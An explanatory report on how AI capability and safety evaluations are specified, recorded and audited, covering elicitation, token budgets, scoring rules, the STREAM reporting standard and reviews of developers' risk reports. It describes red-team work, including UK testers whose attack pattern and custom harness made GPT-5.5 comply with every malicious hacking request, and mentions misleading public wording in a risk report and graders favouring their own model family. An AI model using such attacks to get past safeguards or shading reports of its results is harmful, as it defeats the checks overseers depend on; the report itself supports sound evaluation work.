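# How AI capability and safety evaluations are specified, documented and audited

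## Evaluations, audits and model risk management: the basic ideas

An AI evaluation is a test or measurement of an AI system, with a stated set of tasks, a procedure for running them and a rule for scoring the results. AI developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it. They publish some of the results in a model report, which many companies call a system card or model card. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes run evaluations too. Most of the people who act on the scores, such as hospital staff choosing a product, bank examiners and officials enforcing a new law, did not run or watch the evaluation. They usually could not repeat it either, so they depend on a written account of it.

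A language model produces text in response to text, and evaluators rarely test one on its own. The model usually runs inside a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software that lets it carry out a task. It also has settings, such as how long it may reason before answering, and safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of it. The system under test is the exact combination of model, harness, settings and safeguards. Two laboratories can get different scores for a model of the same name because they tested different combinations.

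### A capability test and a safeguard test

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when the evaluator sets it up to perform well. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. The ability she wants to measure is called the construct. She gives the model 200 multiple-choice questions, one at a time, each with four options, and checks its answers against a key. The model gets 150 right, a score of 75%. (The figures here and in the next example are invented.) Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model knows some science.

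It is harder to determine how much the model knows, because it might have scored 170 with a clearer prompt or more time to reason. Finding such improvements is called elicitation, and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Answers also vary from one run to the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to ask each question several times. It also advises them to define the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure, before running anything, because the definition limits what anyone may later claim from the score.

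A safety evaluation measures how well safeguards hold, or how likely a system is to behave harmfully. In a simple safeguard test, an evaluator writes 100 requests that the developer's policy forbids, such as requests for help breaking into a company's network, and counts the refusals. The model refuses 98. She then wraps the same requests in a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past safeguards, and the model refuses 60. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on her skill at writing jailbreaks, and a more skilled attacker might bring it down to 10.

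Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a single attack pattern that made OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 comply with all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had given them. They built a custom harness to apply the pattern over long exchanges. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the case and concludes that a test with simpler prompts supports only a narrower claim, about resistance to such prompts.

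A refusal is the result the developer hopes for in a safeguard test, but it can distort the score in a capability test. If the model declines a chemistry question because the question looks dangerous, the scoring rule marks the answer wrong, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. OpenAI wants evaluators to report how many answers they lost this way. The International Network asks them to record whether the safeguards were on or off, and why. A reader cannot interpret a low score without this information.

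### Testing a model and auditing a claim

People in the field use the words evaluation, assessment and audit loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models". The company's playbook, published six months later, defined an evaluation as one particular test and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim, which may also draw on documents and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for the study of organisations as well as models, and "assessment" for any activity that measures something or verifies a claim. The playbook's narrower usage is more convenient for readers of a written record because it separates the measurement from the judgement based on it.

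An audit is a more formal kind of assessment. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, adds that the auditor assesses the organisation against transparent criteria. Under NTIA's definition, a company can audit itself or hire a second party to do so, but an external audit requires an independent party. Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose grading them by assurance level.

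Auditing a claim can be very different from testing a model, as a 2026 review shows. In February of that year, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined the argument using non-public material. Part of Anthropic's case relied on a survey of how people at the company used the model. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

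METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations of the model also supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. The claim was therefore probably true, but the record did not support it. More testing of Opus 4.6 would not have revealed the miscounted answer.

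In November METR published both its own measurement of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and an examination of what Anthropic had claimed on that subject in August, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The dispute was partly about wording. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly under two. Anthropic thought that figure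 was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true one might exceed two. The public sentence was defensible, but it would have given readers the wrong degree of confidence, and only someone with access to both versions could notice this. Public readers still can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

### Who needs the record, and for what

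The developer trains the model, or substantially extends its capabilities, and controls most of the information about it. The developer needs a record of its evaluation results to decide whether to release the model, to defend that decision later and to compare versions. It also has a reason to interpret those results generously. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

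A third-party evaluator is an outside body that runs tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, regards this work as a complement to developers' own. The evaluator needs to know exactly which version it is testing, and with which safeguards and settings, or it may publish results for the wrong version or configuration. It also needs to be independent. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators that the companies do not own or govern, and whose pay does not depend on their findings.

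An auditor traces a claim back through the record to the evidence, and may do so without running any tests. The auditor therefore needs the raw results and the reasoning as well as the summary. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. He said auditors mainly need access to people. With a good record, the auditor can at least work out whom to ask, and about what.

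Regulators compare what a company did with what a rule requires, and they have to do this in the same way for many companies, so much depends on how the rule defines the task. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* judges that the law was probably too narrow to change what employers do. Auditors need oversight too, as Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* about the White House's recent accord on AI, though her own firm sells AI assurance.

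The company that deploys the system, such as an employer that uses a language model to sort job applications, has the most specific question: whether the system will work for its own purpose and in its own setting. A general accuracy score isn't enough to tell, because the employer may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and the same system can do well at one and badly at the other. So the deployer needs to know how closely the test conditions matched its own use, and which version the evaluator tested, because the developer may have changed the system since then.

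### The banking precedent

Banks have dealt with a related problem for much longer. They use quantitative models to estimate such things as the chance that a borrower will default, and a wrong or misused model can lose them money. They control this risk through a set of practices called model risk management. A bank first states what the model is for. Before first use, it usually conducts model validation, which checks whether the model performs as expected for that purpose and identifies its limits. Reviewers examine the design and assumptions, and they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, which bankers call outcomes analysis. The bank documents the work and keeps monitoring the model, since customers and markets change. Throughout, it seeks effective challenge, meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force changes.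 US regulators restated these principles in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative and agentic AI. The principle that an accurate model can still be high risk if someone uses it for the wrong job nevertheless applies easily to AI evaluation.

### Why evaluation reports fit these demands badly

AI evaluation reports grew out of research papers and product launches. At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted the settled procedures of software security with his own habit in AI of writing a paper about a flaw he had found and posting it online. At the same meeting, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Companies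 usually publish a model report when they release the product. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the tests of forbidden content, jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) and health questions all begin within five pages, which may be enough for a customer who wants a first impression.

Auditors and supervisors need fixed criteria. A researcher may choose the most interesting measure after seeing the results, but an auditor has to know beforehand what would count as a failure. For this reason, the International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their aims and methods before they collect any data. The evidence must also be traceable, so that someone can get from a headline figure back to the individual answers and the model version that produced them. Finally, the model must be evaluated for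 a named use. This is the hardest requirement to meet for a general-purpose model, because its developer tests only a few of the thousands of uses it is sold for. For example, a score of 75% on science questions has almost no bearing on whether the model should write to a bank's customers about their debts.

Researchers have tried to improve documentation piece by piece, with model cards for models, datasheets for datasets and other cards for benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) rightly points out that each covers only part of an evaluation, so readers have to gather the context for a single result from several places. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes six kinds of information that every evaluation report should include, such as who did the evaluation, what access they had and who reviewed it.

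There is still little agreement on the criteria themselves. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that government evaluators agree that a report should state its objective and its uncertainty, but have not settled how flexible a report template should be. Krywko noted in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit.

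The accounting firm PwC offered one way to begin in its comments to NTIA. Management first asserts, in writing, that its system complies with a named standard, and a third party then gives assurance on that assertion. This puts a claim at the head of the record. The other parts follow in the order in which a reader has to examine them:

1. The claim: what the developer or evaluator wants others to believe, about which system and for which use.
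2. The test protocol: the tasks, the system under test, the elicitation and the scoring rule, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.
3. The validity checks: the search for anything that distorts the score, such as leaked test items or a faulty grader.
4. The statement of uncertainty and limitations: how far the score might move if the evaluators ran the test again, and what the evidence does not cover.
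5. The monitoring plan: what the developer or deployer will watch after release, and which changes call for a new test.
6. The external audit: an independent party's examination of all the parts above, against stated criteria.

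## Specifying what an evaluation is meant to show

Suppose a developer plans to publish a small model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it on their own computers. The draft model report says that the model "has limited cyber capabilities". No test could disprove this claim, because it doesn't specify what the model cannot do, how hard anyone tried to get the model to do it, or what counts as "limited". If the developer defines "limited" only after running the tests, almost any score will fit.

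A specification written before the first run prevents this. It states the decision the evaluation will inform, the claim, the construct, the task set, the system under test, the budget, the scoring rule and the threshold at which the decision would change. Evaluators who follow the preregistration process described by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also draft the results report and have colleagues review it before they start work on the model.

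### The decision and the claim

The specification starts with the decision the evaluation will inform, because that decision determines how much evidence is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports advice from INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation and security, that evaluators with few resources settle which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. This is good advice for well-funded evaluators too. If the developer would publish the weights whatever the score, the test has no bearing on that decision. In this case the developer has a real alternative, since it can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off users.

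The decision also determines what kind of claim the developer needs. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds in its May 2026 playbook, and the choice of harness depends on which kind of claim the evaluator wants to support.

A claim about capability under strong elicitation concerns what a system can do when the setup draws out its strongest credible performance. The evaluator should therefore use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A poor harness can hide the ability altogether. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness used compaction, which preserves task-relevant information during long sessions, so a harness without it would have understated the model's ability. The evaluator has to report the score, the elicitation effort and the budget, and explain why the setup fairly represents the ability claimed.

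A controlled comparison is meant to show that one system outperforms another under shared conditions. If the harness were tuned to one of the two, nobody could tell whether the model or the harness had produced the difference. The evaluator therefore keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one shared harness or a small set of standard ones chosen beforehand. The report should state the tokens and money each system used and any known limitations of the shared setup. Sometimes each system runs in its own optimised harness instead, which can be useful to a buyer, but OpenAI wants the report to label this as a comparison of whole systems.

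An evaluator testing whether safeguards are robust has to specify the attacker's skill and resources, then build the strongest credible attack within those limits, including any harness such an attacker would write. The UK testers who broke GPT-5.5's safeguards built their harness with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A weak attack makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, but OpenAI also warns that testers with an unrealistically large budget can overstate the danger. The evidence for a robustness claim should describe which safeguards were on, how they were attacked and how much effort went into the attack.

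The fictional developer needs a claim about capability under strong elicitation. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards, so a high refusal rate would provide little reassurance, and it doesn't matter much whether a competitor's model is better or worse.

OpenAI's scheme does not cover claims about how likely a system is to misbehave of its own accord. The company says more work is needed to understand how the choice of harness affects tests of this behavior. Evaluators therefore have less guidance for making these claims, which many safety evaluations exist to support.

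### The construct and the tasks

An operational definition replaces a topic such as "cyber capability" with an event that an evaluator can see happen or fail to happen, such as "taking control of a small company's network, starting from one ordinary employee's account and without human help." The International Network also wants the definition to list what it excludes. The developer might exclude finding unknown flaws in widely used software, deceiving staff, and evading defenders who are watching the network. Readers then know that a low score has no bearing on those abilities.

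The Network also advises evaluators to measure the components of a construct separately where they can. A model may fail to take over a computer network because it cannot plan a long attack or because it has lost track of a password it found hours earlier. A single score does not distinguish these causes, even though a better harness might quickly fix the second.

Careful testing can be useless if it measures the wrong thing. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and other US civil society groups, describes a trial of that guidance, AI 800-2. The alliance used it to test whether several language models steered homebuyers towards particular areas by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the highest-stakes choices were in the guidance's opening part, on what to measure and why. An evaluator could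 follow the rest of the guidance, measure how relevant the recommended houses were, and miss the discrimination. The signatories want NIST to make testing for discrimination an explicit objective wherever civil rights law applies. That seems right for housing and lending, where a purely technical team may not think of it.

Evaluators next choose a set of tasks, often an existing benchmark, which comes with a scoring method. The Network asks them to record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome of interest. For example, in a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver breaks into a small target to retrieve hidden text. This task is related to attacking a company, but a cyber range, which simulates a whole computer network, is closer to a real attack.

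The tasks must also be hard enough. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber exercises, the longest of which takes a human about 12 hours. A suite that is this easy for a model can show that the model has an ability, but not how far that ability extends. Evaluators should also check whether the tasks have leaked into training data.

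### The system under test and its budget

The specification should name the company that serves the model, as well as the exact model, harness, settings and safeguards. The International Network asks for the company's name because providers may run the same model with different limits on input length or at lower numerical precision.

The budget is the limit the evaluator sets on tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), attempts, hours and money. It can affect the score as much as the choice of model does. OpenAI cites an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. For example, a 59% gain would take a system from 10 completed attack steps to about 16.

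A score measured under a token cap is a lower bound on ability, provided that the successes are genuine and the system did not cheat the scorer. An attempt that needs 40 million tokens counts as a failure under a cap of 10 million, even though the model could have finished it under a cap of 100 million. If each attempt ends at its first success, raising the cap can add successes but cannot remove any. When scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, some of the remaining failures are probably attempts that the evaluator cut short. OpenAI wants reports to describe such a result as performance under the given harness and budget, and to say that it is only a lower bound.

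A lower bound is good support for a claim that a model can do something, but poor support for our developer's intended claim that it can't. For that, the developer would want to see the scores level off well before the budget runs out. Even then some doubt remains, because *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a limit on turns, a timeout or poor handling of long sessions can also flatten the curve.

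AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On the narrower exercises, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens.

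More compute does not help on every evaluation, though. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that the models had to respond to, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack.

The specification should also say how many answers a model may submit and what it learns after each one. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that the system had saved its answer. Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks where they tested it. Feedback on correctness made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. Whether to allow such feedback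 depends on whether it would be available in the use in question. For example, an attacker finds out at once whether a stolen password works, but a patient who asks a model about a rash does not find out whether the answer was right.

The number of attempts also affects how dangerous a low success rate is. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $20. An attacker would need 20 attempts on average, so a success would cost about $400. Many criminals could afford this. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

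### The scoring rule and the threshold

The scoring rule for a network takeover can be simply whether the model has retrieved a file planted on the main server, which a program can check. Long written answers are harder to score, and evaluators often use another language model as the judge. The International Network advises them to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine scores easily instead of what they wanted to know. The specification should also name the judge's version. NFHA found that its housing test stops working if the judge's provider withdraws that version, and it recommends planning for a replacement.

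The rule for combining repeated attempts can reverse the conclusion drawn from a result. If a system succeeds in 70% of independent attempts at a task, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.3⁵) but about a 17% chance of succeeding in all five (0.7⁵). An attacker needs only one success, so the developer in our example should count a network as lost if the model takes it over even once. A company that wants a system to issue refunds unsupervised needs it to succeed every time, so it should use the 17% figure.

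Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that reliability should be an evaluation objective in its own right. The university's researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. The researchers suggest that a system with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does.

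Finally, the threshold links the score to the decision. It needs to cover the case in which the model fails every task but is still making progress when the budget runs out. The developer's vague sentence could then become the following specification, with all details invented.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Publish the weights, or offer the model only through the developer's servers |
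| Claim | Under strong elicitation, the model cannot take control of a small company's network without human help |
| Construct | Gaining control of the main server, starting from one ordinary employee's account. Excludes unknown software flaws, deception of staff, active defenders, and any ability that others might add by training the model further |
| Task set | Ten unpublished simulated networks; the evaluator develops the harness on four others |
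| System under test | Version 1.3 at its highest reasoning setting, safeguards removed, with a command line, compaction and a harness built for network attacks |
| Budget | Five attempts per network, each of up to 100 million tokens, with progress recorded at 1, 10, 30 and 100 million |
| Scoring rule | A program checks for the planted file. One success in five attempts counts as control of that network. A reviewer reads the log of every success |
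| Threshold | Control of any network: keep the weights private. No control, and no further progress after 30 million tokens: publish. No control, but progress still rising: inconclusive, so keep the weights private until a larger test settles the matter |

An outsider could now tell if the developer's claim was wrong. The specification also lets readers estimate the cost of testing the claim, since 50 attempts at 100 million tokens each could use 5 billion tokens. Many outside evaluators could not afford that, and the International Network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Until such methods work, an evaluator with little money can make a narrower claim, for instance about attackers who use no more than 10 million tokens. The specification excludes further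 training, which is a serious weakness because people who download weights often train them further, but readers can at least see the exclusion and ask about it.

### Fixed protocols and tailored elicitation

An evaluator who compares many models has good reason to test them all the same way, because readers can then attribute a difference in scores to the models. AISI capped its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens for this reason, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. It uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When it enlarged the task set and moved to new software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup, as OpenAI notes with approval. A fixed protocol also gives the evaluator fewer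 chances to favour one model, even unintentionally.

A fixed cap, however, holds back some models more than others. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do, so a low cap hides part of the progress between them. On its cyber exercises, the best models had a time horizon at 80% reliability of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A fixed protocol can therefore mislead even about how fast models are improving, the question it is best suited to answer.

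Tailored elicitation avoids understating ability, but it has no clear stopping point, and the result depends on the skill, patience and motives of whoever does it. A developer has more reason to elicit thoroughly on the benchmarks it advertises than on tests of dangerous abilities that might delay a release.

Repeated tuning can also fit the harness to the quirks of particular test items. To prevent this, the International Network recommends splitting the items into three separate sets. The evaluator examines the first set, perhaps two to five items, closely to see how the model behaves, uses another 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and keeps the last 20–30% unseen until the final run. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. They can leave small benchmarks with few items for the reported score, such as 40 to 60 on a test of 200 questions. The Network also asks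 evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would help an auditor spot uneven effort.

Evaluators can resolve part of the conflict by separating how a model produces its answers from how they grade them. The Network says that grading should always be the same across models, while prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to learn what each model can do. McFadyen and colleagues suggest plotting scores against a wide range of compute and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. This removes much of the distortion from a low compute cap, but they acknowledge that a shared setup may still fail to bring out everything a model can do.

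Running both a shared baseline harness and one tailored to the model is often sensible. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test in Codex, which they can then try to beat with their own harness. A much higher tailored score suggests that the baseline understates the model's ability. Codex would be less suitable for comparing models from different companies, since OpenAI builds it and may have fitted it to its own models. For decisions about a dangerous ability, the tailored score should carry more weight, because missing the ability is usually worse than overestimating it. A buyer choosing between two products will learn more from testing both in the same harness, at a budget the buyer would actually pay for.

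### What NIST and the International Network cover

NIST published AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. The NIST announcement describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI systems. The first of its three parts covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. The second covers designing the protocol, running the evaluation, tracking results and debugging. The third covers statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and wording claims so that they don't go beyond the evidence.

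NIST's draft best practices cover only automated benchmarks and focus mostly on capability. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft describes such tests as most useful for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less useful for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people working with the system.

The International Network completed its own document in July 2026. It builds on NIST's draft and is meant for third-party evaluators, particularly new ones. After an introduction, it covers the choice of objectives and existing benchmarks, and then the protocol, elicitation, code, test runs and debugging. On elicitation, it offers advice aimed at third-party evaluators but refers them to NIST's draft for more detail. It has no separate part on analysing and reporting results, and it leaves the interpretation of results out of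 scope. It also leaves out:

- the building of new evaluations
- safeguard testing and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps
- expert assessments of whether a system can do specialised professional work
- tests of how likely a system is to behave in certain ways
- studies of human uplift, meaning how much a system improves what a person can do
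- open-world evaluations, an emerging field.

These omissions include much of what matters most in evaluating dangerous abilities, though they are reasonable in a document for beginners. The fictional developer's test is agentic and uses newly built networks, both of which fall outside the Network's guidance. NIST's draft does cover agents, and the Network refers readers to it for that. The Network also plans further work on best practice, especially for agents.

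NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. Its AI centre's announcements in early December 2026, eight months after the comment period closed, did not include one, so an evaluator who claims to follow AI 800-2 is following a draft. The centre has published other documents in the meantime, including AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmark results. On 24 November it released another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for superintelligence, and the draft covers uplift, which the International Network left out.

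## Recording a test so that others can check it

A specification sets out what an evaluator intends to do, but anyone who wants to interpret or repeat the test also needs a record of what the evaluator did. A small gap in that record can make two correct scores seem to contradict each other. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, found after a long investigation that the scores differed because the evaluators had used different harnesses.

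### What to keep

The record should begin with who wrote the questions or tasks, when and in which languages they were written, how many there are, and whether the evaluator used all of them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, gives the example of asking a model who the prime minister of Canada is, a fair question whose right answer depends on the date.

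A model's name is often not enough to identify it. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex under the same name. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). A score reported for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without a date could belong to either version.

The settings take up more room. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation itself, asks people who submit scores to disclose:

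- the decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are
- the reasoning budget and the maximum output length
- the harness, its version and how it handles long contexts
- the test set and the number of attempts.

The evaluator should keep the exact prompts and the grader's instructions. If the grader is automated, the evaluator should also record its version and how often people checked its verdicts. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can allow for bias.

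Exclusions are easy to leave out of a test's record, and they can change how models rank. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, compared an unreleased model with earlier ones on several biology tests. Two of the earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of these tests. After SecureBio corrected for the refusals, both models scored higher than the new one.

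Finally, the evaluator should keep the run logs, which contain the model's answer to every question and the grade it received. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation framework, and used the logs to compare their results with the official ones answer by answer. On one benchmark, the rerun used different questions despite following the same recipe, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real but poor answers. From the average scores alone, the researchers would have learned only that the results differed. Even with the logs, they could not always find the cause of a mismatch, because some records lacked details of how the model had been run.

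### From model cards to long model reports

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card, a standard format for developers to describe a model and report its performance. AI companies adopted the name, and their reports grew longer. In Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone runs from page 88 to page 103. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven developers, counts more than ten evaluations in that section and lists no chemical or biological evaluations for DeepSeek's R1.

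Today's reports also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models and has a change log, and OpenAI published a separate card for the August versions a month later. An auditor therefore has to note which edition she read.

A long report can still omit important details. Developers often present their tests in the style of a scientific paper, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that developers frequently left out basic facts about method. Some had also modified published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. The researchers partly blamed commercial schedules, which force several teams to test and write under pressure.

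### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting benchmark tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on the draft. It has 28 criteria in six categories. For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it includes all of the minimum information, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the rest. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test.

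| Category | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability and the threat in question; whether a score could be strong evidence either way; one sample question and answer | Why the test is suitable; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose them beforehand; how typical the sample is |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how; whether human graders agreed, or whether anyone validated an automated one | How the developer chose any subset of questions; quality checks on the key; how graders settled disagreements; a statistic for agreement |
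| Model elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards; attempts to get past them; a list of elicitation methods | Any difference in ability from the released version; the effort spent on getting past safeguards; details of prompts, token limits and temperature |
| Model performance (3) | The main score, with a measure of uncertainty; results under changed conditions, or a statement that there are none | Number of runs; the reason for choosing that statistic |
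| Baseline performance (5) | Number and qualifications of the people who took the test, their scores, time and resources; or the reason for having no human baseline, and another comparison | How the developer recruited and motivated them; the uncertainty in their scores; differences from the model's test; or support for the reason given |
| Results interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and its effect on decisions; what would have changed it; likely improvement in the next 3–6 months; time for review before release; whether there was notable disagreement | How much each test contributed; whether the developer registered its interpretation beforehand; when a later model might reach a threshold; the review time in figures; how the company handled the disagreement |

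Under the criteria on threat relevance, developers should state what a score means. In one of the standard's example answers, a fictional developer runs a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. Because the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, while a higher score is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing. Without this explanation, a reader might treat 59% and 61% as equally informative.

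The standard sets strict requirements for automated graders because some have recognised answers from models in their own family and scored them more leniently. The elicitation criteria cover safeguards because safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is.

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum to be the most useful performance figures in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can do harm.

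Elicitation matters for the human baseline too, because people who are tired, badly paid or short of time will do poorly, which makes the model look more dangerous by comparison. STREAM gives no credit for information in other documents, so the developer has to give the baseline in its own report even if the benchmark's creators have already published it. This seems a little harsh, but it saves the reader from searching through other papers.

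The last category covers the company's judgement as well as its tests. Safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a release, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose how long the review took. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights must also predict improvements over the next 12 to 24 months, since it cannot take the weights back.

STREAM grades only how tests are reported. A developer can earn full credit for admitting that it never validated its automated grader, if it briefly explains why. A perfect score would therefore mean that outsiders had enough information to judge the tests, even though the tests themselves might be bad.

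### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. The reports dated from April to June 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time.

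For most of the tests, two of the researchers separately graded the report against every applicable criterion and wrote down a reason for each grade. Only one did this for Gemini, because time was short. All three then met to discuss the grades and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

Together, the three reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall count, and fully satisfied eight. No single test came close to 16. OpenAI earned at least partial credit on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but on only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

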